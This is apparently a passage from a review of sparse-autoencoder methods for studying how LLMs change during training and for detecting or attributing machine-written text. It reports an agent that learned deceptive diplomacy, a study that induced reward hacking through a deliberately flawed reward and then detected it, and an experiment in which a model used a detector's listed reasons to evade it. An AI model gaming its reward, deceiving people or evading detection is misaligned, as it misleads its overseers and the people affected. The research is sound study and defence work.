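In a second study, Yan and colleagues gave the task to 32 volunteers and collected 277 responses. The study covered 18 hypotheses, 12 from meta-features and six from the LLM summaries, with five pairs of samples for each. Participants first judged five pairs without a hypothesis, then the same five with one. They spent about ten minutes on average, and three, chosen at random, received $25.

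Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. The table shows how they did with each one.

| Hypothesis | Source | Change with training | Accuracy | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims spheres of sovereignty | SAE | More | 100% | +52 |
| Focuses on attacking Germany | LLM | More | 89% | +41 |
| Adopts an imperial persona | SAE | More | 83% | +35 |
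| Issues ultimatums | SAE | More | 80% | +32 |
| Builds coalitions against a shared enemy | SAE | More | 75% | +27 |
| Analyzes other players' incentives | SAE | More | 71% | +23 |
| Asserts military strength | SAE | More | 62% | +15 |
| Reflects on its own manipulation | SAE | More | 60% | +12 |
| Proposes reciprocal exchanges | SAE | More | 46% | −2 |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | More | 33% | −15 |
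| Takes an aggressive diplomatic tone | LLM | More | 33% | −15 |
| Produces corrupted text | SAE | More | 29% | −19 |
| Triggers tool or environment errors | SAE | Less | 25% | −23 |
| Uses diplomacy to deceive | LLM | More | 25% | −23 |
| Takes risks in its opening moves | LLM | More | 22% | −26 |
| Suffers early elimination | LLM | Less | 20% | −28 |
| Negotiates in foreign languages | SAE | More | 20% | −28 |
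| Struggles with the tool for orders | LLM | Less | 0% | −48 |

People's accuracy with the hypotheses averages 48%, the same as without any. The 12 hypotheses from SAE meta-features average 57%, and the six from the summaries average 32%. Seven of the 12 helped people, but only one of the six did, even though the three developers had rated the summaries' hypotheses most helpful. Yan and colleagues conclude that findings that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless" to people.

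Each row is based on very little data. If half of the 277 responses were given with a hypothesis, each of the 18 hypotheses received just under eight responses. Someone guessing on eight pairs would get six or more right 14% of the time and two or fewer right equally often, so about five hypotheses would score at least 75% or at most 25% by luck. Eleven did, so the hypotheses probably influenced people's answers, some for better and some for worse. But the results for individual hypotheses could easily change in a larger study.

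Every published uplift also equals the accuracy minus the same overall baseline of 48%, although participants saw identical pairs with and without the hypothesis. If the five pairs for one hypothesis were harder than the rest, that hypothesis would seem to lower accuracy when the drop came from the difficulty of the pairs.

A misunderstanding may explain some of the worst scores. All three hypotheses about behaviors that *decreased* scored 25% or below. To use them, participants had to identify which sample showed the behavior and then choose the other one as later. Participants who forgot this reversal would have answered wrong whenever they recognized the behavior correctly. This could explain why people got every answer wrong for the hypothesis about the agent's trouble with the tool for orders, when guessing would have gotten about half right.

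Yan and colleagues blame the short samples and the rarity of some behaviors. They say they chose samples for the human study from passages where a latent was active, so that participants would see relevant text, but in several pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis, neither sample contained any foreign text. This hypothesis raised the LLM judges' accuracy by 34 points and lowered people's by 28, so a hypothesis that helps LLM judges won't necessarily help people.

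The task also differs from a developer's work, because a developer who suspected that the agent was switching languages would search the records rather than guess from two paragraphs. A longer study with a browsing tool would be more realistic. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a design for studying models that sort texts into categories. Participants met the researchers for two hours, had a tutorial and practice, and then spent 30 minutes exploring which latents were associated with a model's predictions and mistakes.

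### Giving the findings to an untrained agent

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the findings could improve play. They had the original Qwen3, before its Diplomacy training, play France in ten games with the usual system prompt and in ten with a list of ten behaviors added to the prompt, each with three examples from training. The average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65, with a reported p-value of 0.006.

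The reported significance doesn't match ten games per condition. The standard deviations were 2.24 without the list and 8.06 with it, so the test statistic for n games per condition is

t = 5.45 / √(2.24²/n + 8.06²/n)

This gives 2.06 for ten games and 2.91 for 20. Yan and colleagues report 2.91, so either they ran 40 games in total or the result is weaker than it seems, with a p-value slightly above 0.05.

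The percentage is hard to interpret as well. The score is probably the one that Duffy and colleagues defined:

score = last year alive + supply centers + years remaining after a win

The last term is zero without a win. If the years count from 1900, a France that survives to 1925 with 13 centers scores 38 points, 25 of them for survival. Counting from another year would change the percentage but not the gain of 5.45 points, equal to about five more centers.

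The experiment also doesn't show that the SAE's findings in particular made the difference. Much of the list encourages the agent to be bold and to threaten others, and Duffy and colleagues had already improved play with aggressive handwritten instructions. Devstral-Small, a much smaller model, won nine of ten games as France when given the strongest version of those instructions, up from three, and captured nearly twice as many centers. A handwritten prompt of similar length and tone would have been a useful control.

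Two of the ten behaviors, attacking Germany and taking calculated risks, also closely match hypotheses from the LLM summaries, although Yan and colleagues attribute the whole list to the SAE meta-features. They added all ten at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which ones helped. The list did not include the Napoleon persona.

### Later work on training checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used an SAE to track a small Qwen model across 13 checkpoints as it learned to solve math problems. They trained the SAE on the model's own activations, pooled from all the checkpoints, so that each latent keeps the same meaning throughout. For latent f, the change is

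Δ_f = (average activation at the last checkpoint) − (average activation before training)

They record these activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so longer answers can't inflate them.

About ten latents accounted for most of the change. The ones that rose mainly reflected arithmetic symbols, LaTeX markers and breaks between steps. The ones that fell reflected the objects and units in the problems. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 training steps. The researchers then added the directions of the rising latents to the untrained model's activations. This raised the share of answers that were correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers in a form the grading program could recognize. In a longer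 run of 2,000 further steps, accuracy regardless of format improved from 30.0% to 40.8%.

This kind of intervention could show whether the latents behind Napoleon or the duplicate messages affect play, but it requires the trained model's weights. The shared SAE also isn't available until the last checkpoint exists, so it can't give an early warning during a run.

Other researchers try to predict changes before training begins. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses SAE latents to find which concepts distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in the training data, then trains a model to check whether it learns them. It also groups latents, but by when they activate, so the groups don't depend on the accuracy of the labels.

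People watching a live run need to connect a change in the text with the scores and settings that might explain it. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), published in November, still lists a unified view of this kind as future work.

A fair test of early warning would also need runs in which researchers know when a bad habit began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such runs by adding a known flaw to the reward:

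reward = LLM judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer shows the flaw, otherwise 0)

The flaws included bonuses for praising one's own answer or using particular words. They trained Qwen3-4B, which learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. They then used these runs to test an LLM agent that reads the training records and tries to identify when the exploitation began. Researchers could use the same records to check whether an SAE detects the new habit earlier, and how many false alarms it raises first.

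## Telling machine text from human text and one model's text from another's

In the comparisons so far, the analyst knew who wrote each text and looked for differences between the authors. Those differences can also help identify who wrote a text of unknown origin. Teachers use detectors to flag essays that a chatbot may have written, and conferences use them to vet peer reviews. A wrong verdict can harm someone, so it matters whether that person can see and dispute the reasons for it. SAE latents can provide reasons in words, but a latent that identifies an author well may reveal nothing about how that author behaves.

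### How a classifier on latents reaches a verdict

The simplest classifier starts from the SAE embedding, which holds each latent's highest value in the text. Training on texts of known origin gives each latent i a weight w_i, which is positive if the latent points to a machine and negative if it points to a person. For a new text with latent values v_i, the classifier computes

z = b + Σ w_i v_i

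P(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here b is a fixed offset. This is logistic regression, and each product w_i v_i is one latent's contribution to the classification. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero, leaving few enough contributing latents for a person to read through.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a peer review written by Llama 3.1. Some latents, including those for words such as "thorough", "potential" and "limitations", raised the score toward "machine" by a total of 3.71. Others lowered it toward "human" by 0.43, and the offset lowered it by another 0.37. The final score, z = 2.91, corresponds to a 95% probability that a machine wrote the review.

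The latents with the largest contributions over many texts roughly describe an author's style. This list can omit traits that distinguish the authors, because if two latents respond to the same habit, the penalty may keep one and drop the other.

### Naming the source model without an SAE

A classifier can accurately identify which model wrote a text without using an SAE. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which represents a whole text as a list of numbers, to identify the source of an answer, using 10,000 answers from each chatbot. On 1,000 further answers from each, the classifier named the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

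To find out what gave the chatbots away, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
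| Paraphrased by another language model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Much of the evidence is in word choice, since accuracy stays near 89% even when the words are shuffled. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%. Typical phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

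Sun and colleagues take the results for paraphrases and translations as evidence that meaning matters more than exact wording. That may be too strong, because a paraphrase can preserve the order of the points, the amount of detail and the layout as well as the meaning. The results also don't show that a detector would still work if someone tried to disguise the source, because each new classifier was trained on texts altered in the same way as the test texts. A detector trained on unaltered answers might do much worse on a paraphrase.

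They also had ChatGPT compare pairs of answers and summarize what it found. It described GPT-4o's answers as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude's as concise and direct, with little formatting. These descriptions are easier to understand than a list of phrases, but they can't explain the classifier's accuracy, since any chatbot will sometimes give a short, plain answer.

A classifier of this kind can choose only among the models whose text it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to GPT-4o. Models can also pick up another model's style through fine-tuning. After Llama and Gemma base models were fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, when guessing would give 50%. A text labeled "ChatGPT" may therefore come from a different model that was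 trained on ChatGPT's answers.

A classifier that can tell two models' text apart doesn't prove that the models differ in any way that matters. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell them apart, even when only the random seed differed.

### Latents for particular models and subjects

Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, used latents to study what separates machine text from human text. Their reader model was Gemma 2 2B, and they used publicly available SAEs for its even-numbered layers. The texts came mainly from a collection made for a workshop at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. The collection includes human writing and the output of many models, from older ones such as OPT and mT5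 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.

For each text, they summed each latent's values over all tokens and gave the sums to XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text. At layer 16, the latents beat the leading earlier system on this collection. They also beat the reader's raw activations on both the training texts and separate test sets, though scores were somewhat lower on the test sets.

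Kuznetsov and colleagues think the latents did better because an SAE separates concepts that overlap in the raw activations. However, they averaged the activations over tokens but summed the latents, so only the latents gave the classifier direct information about text length. Since some of the older models wrote much shorter texts, length could explain part of the latents' advantage.

They then tested latents one at a time, classifying a text by whether the latent's sum exceeded a cutoff. Some latents worked for most subjects and newer models, while others worked mainly for one subject or family of models. To interpret them, the researchers read the texts with the highest values and also tried steering, which means changing the reader's activations while it writes:

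**x**′ = **x** + λ A_max **d**_i

Here **d**_i is the latent's direction in the decoder, A_max is the latent's highest value in a reference collection, and λ sets the strength, from −4 to 4. GPT-4o then described how the text changed as λ rose. The table gives shortened versions of both interpretations.

| Latent | Most useful for | Texts with the highest values | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|---|
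| 3608 | Most subjects, newer models | Numbers, brackets and words out of place | Long sentences with many clauses |
| 4645 | Most subjects, newer models | Long stories made of stock phrases | Confident claims, even when speculative |
| 8264 | GPT-3.5 and later GPT models | Wordy, obvious instructions | The same idea repeated |
| 6513 | Finance | Informal, opinionated speech | Unnecessary background |
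| 14953 | Medicine | Advice such as "you should" | A dense academic tone |
| 1416 | WikiHow guides | Scientific texts with missing formulas | Philosophical or metaphorical digressions |

The interpretations from steering and from reading the texts agree fairly well for latent 8264, but differ greatly for several others. For example, one of the texts with the highest values for latent 3608 is a list of tips that degenerates into bare numbers, continuing up to 90, which doesn't fit the interpretation "complex sentence structure". The mismatch is understandable because steering adds the latent's direction at every token, while in real text the latent activates on only a few. Steering shows how the direction affects what Gemma writes, but reading the texts is a better guide to what distinguishes machine text from human text.

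Existing labels were no more reliable. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels for latents, described latent 4645 as responding to keywords about diabetes. An analyst who relied on that label would have discarded one of the most useful latents in the study.

The latents that worked for most newer models did worse than chance on older families such as Flan and T0. Student essays and restaurant reviews were the hardest to classify. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that machine text is easy to recognize when it comes from a default prompt and much harder when the prompt asks for a personal, informal style. Their latents therefore describe the style models usually write in, which a user can change with one instruction.

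### A detector that lists its reasons

In October 2026, Dugan and colleagues built a complete detector from latents. They again used Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs at four layers and about 65,000 latents in total. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled each latent and then, using only the label, estimated how strongly the latent would activate on 50 texts. Each label's score is the correlation between these estimates and the true ranking. They discarded latents whose labels scored below 0.7, because an explanation people can't understand would be little help in appealing the detector's verdict.

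This filter can still pass a misleading label. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the collection, the label "Tom" will get a perfect score, and its error will show up only on new text.

They tried the filtered latents in three settings: ordinary Gemma with the SAEs as released, ordinary Gemma with SAEs they had trained further on the detection texts, and Gemma fine-tuned as a detector, with the SAEs adapted to that version. The table gives each detector's AUC; random guessing would give 0.5.

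| Detector | Texts like the training data | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Ordinary Gemma, released SAEs | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Ordinary Gemma, adapted SAEs | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, adapted SAEs | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

RAID is a separate collection covering 11 models. The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on familiar texts but did much worse on the COLING test set, while ordinary Gemma with adapted SAEs did well on both. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the base model learned to represent machine text during its original training. They also caution that the training and test collections share some subjects, such as Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts, so new kinds of text may be harder to classify.

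On the COLING test set, the best SAE detector caught 89.2% of machine texts at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. The share of flagged texts that are false alarms depends on how many of the texts are machine-written. If a chatbot wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, the detector would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so about a third of the flagged essays would be human-written.

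In a second experiment on the features, Dugan and colleagues trained each detector on human peer reviews and reviews by one model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B, then tested it on reviews by other models. The table shows the percentage of machine reviews each detector caught, again when set to flag 5% of human reviews.

| Trained on | Detector | Qwen 2.5 72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
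|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 100 | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary Gemma, adapted SAEs | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Gemma, adapted SAEs | 99.9 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama | Counts of grammar, punctuation and function words | 99.3 | 70.9 | 79.1 |
| Llama | Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 99.0 | 96.1 | 33.9 |
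| Llama | Ordinary Gemma, adapted SAEs | 100 | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| Llama | Fine-tuned Gemma, adapted SAEs | 96.2 | 43.1 | 30.0 |

The latents from ordinary Gemma carried over best, and fine-tuning Gemma as a detector seems to have tied it more closely to one model's quirks. But simple counts did almost as well when trained on GPT-4o, so these reviews are easy to recognize, and Dugan and colleagues suspect that something incidental in the collection is the reason. All five models also date from 2024, so the experiment can't show whether the same features would identify text from a 2026 model.

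To test whether the listed reasons were the real ones, the researchers asked Gemini to rewrite 2,500 machine texts from each collection to seem human, changing as little as possible. With only a general instruction, Gemini changed the verdict on at most 8.7% of the texts the detector had caught. When it also received the detector's main reasons and could revise up to three times, it changed 20% to 97% of verdicts, depending on the detector. The reasons therefore affect the verdict, and anyone who can read them can use them to evade detection.

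The lowest rates, around 20%, were for ordinary Gemma with adapted SAEs on peer reviews. Dugan and colleagues explain that this detector spreads its evidence over about 150 latents, so the ten main reasons on each side can't cover it all. Spreading the evidence makes the detector harder to fool, but it also means that a person who challenges a verdict sees only part of that evidence.

### The latent for periods

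Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that an accurate latent can mislead. They compared classifiers on 113 tasks and found that adding SAE latents to the usual methods brought no overall benefit. In one task, telling human text from GPT-3.5 text, a single latent from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B achieved an AUC of 0.82, but it activated mainly on periods and other punctuation.

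The researchers looked at how the texts ended, because their classifiers used only the activations at the last token. The machine texts more often ended with a period and the human texts more often with a space. For a cue that is either present or absent, with frequency p_m in machine texts and p_h in human ones,

AUC = 1/2 + (p_m − p_h)/2

A cue that is 64 percentage points more common in machine texts would thus be enough to give an AUC of 0.82. The difference may not come from GPT-3.5, since whoever assembled the collection could have trimmed the spaces from one group and not the other. The SAE didn't cause this problem, since an ordinary classifier that Kantamneni and colleagues applied to 2.8 million tokens of other text was also most active on punctuation.

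The latent that counts most strongly toward human authorship in one of Dugan and colleagues' detectors seems to have a similar origin. It responds to a comma at the start of a new line, and when active it lowers z by 1.56 on average, which divides the odds of machine authorship by nearly five. People rarely begin a line with a comma. Kuznetsov and colleagues had already found such commas in the human texts of the same collection and concluded that they were probably a side effect of how its compilers had processed the texts. The same method does well on RAID, so the detector can't depend on this cue alone, but it wouldn't be reasonable to use the cue as evidence of whether a student wrote a text.

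An analyst can expose such a cue by examining the tokens on which the latent activates, removing the cue from every text, and testing the classifier again. Here it would be enough to delete final punctuation and spaces and rejoin the broken lines. If accuracy collapses, the classifier had learned little besides the cue. Sun and colleagues in effect ran this test when they removed all punctuation and formatting, and accuracy fell by only two percentage points. New texts, collected and stored the same way for both authors, would show whether a remaining cue comes from an author's writing or from how the original texts were collected.

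Dugan and colleagues argue against discarding every formatting cue, because a quirk that a model shows in all contexts is fair evidence of authorship. That is reasonable for identifying the author but not enough for describing how the model behaves, and SAEs tend to favor fixed cues over behavior that takes many forms. Some distinctive traits, such as Grok-4's offers of further help, describe what a model does for its users, but the strongest signs in the peer reviews mostly don't. For example, GPT-4o's reviews often had double colons after bold headings, and human reviewers more often began sentences with "I" or wrote that something "seems" to be the case.

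The word "thorough" was among the strongest signs of a Llama review, but this doesn't by itself show that Llama praises papers too readily. The latent activates on the word whether or not the praise is deserved, and would presumably also activate on "not thorough". To test for leniency, a researcher could remove the word from all the reviews, have a judge rate how favorable each one is, and compare the ratings for Llama's reviews with those for human reviews of the same papers. If the ratings were equal, "thorough" would still help identify Llama but would not be evidence of leniency.
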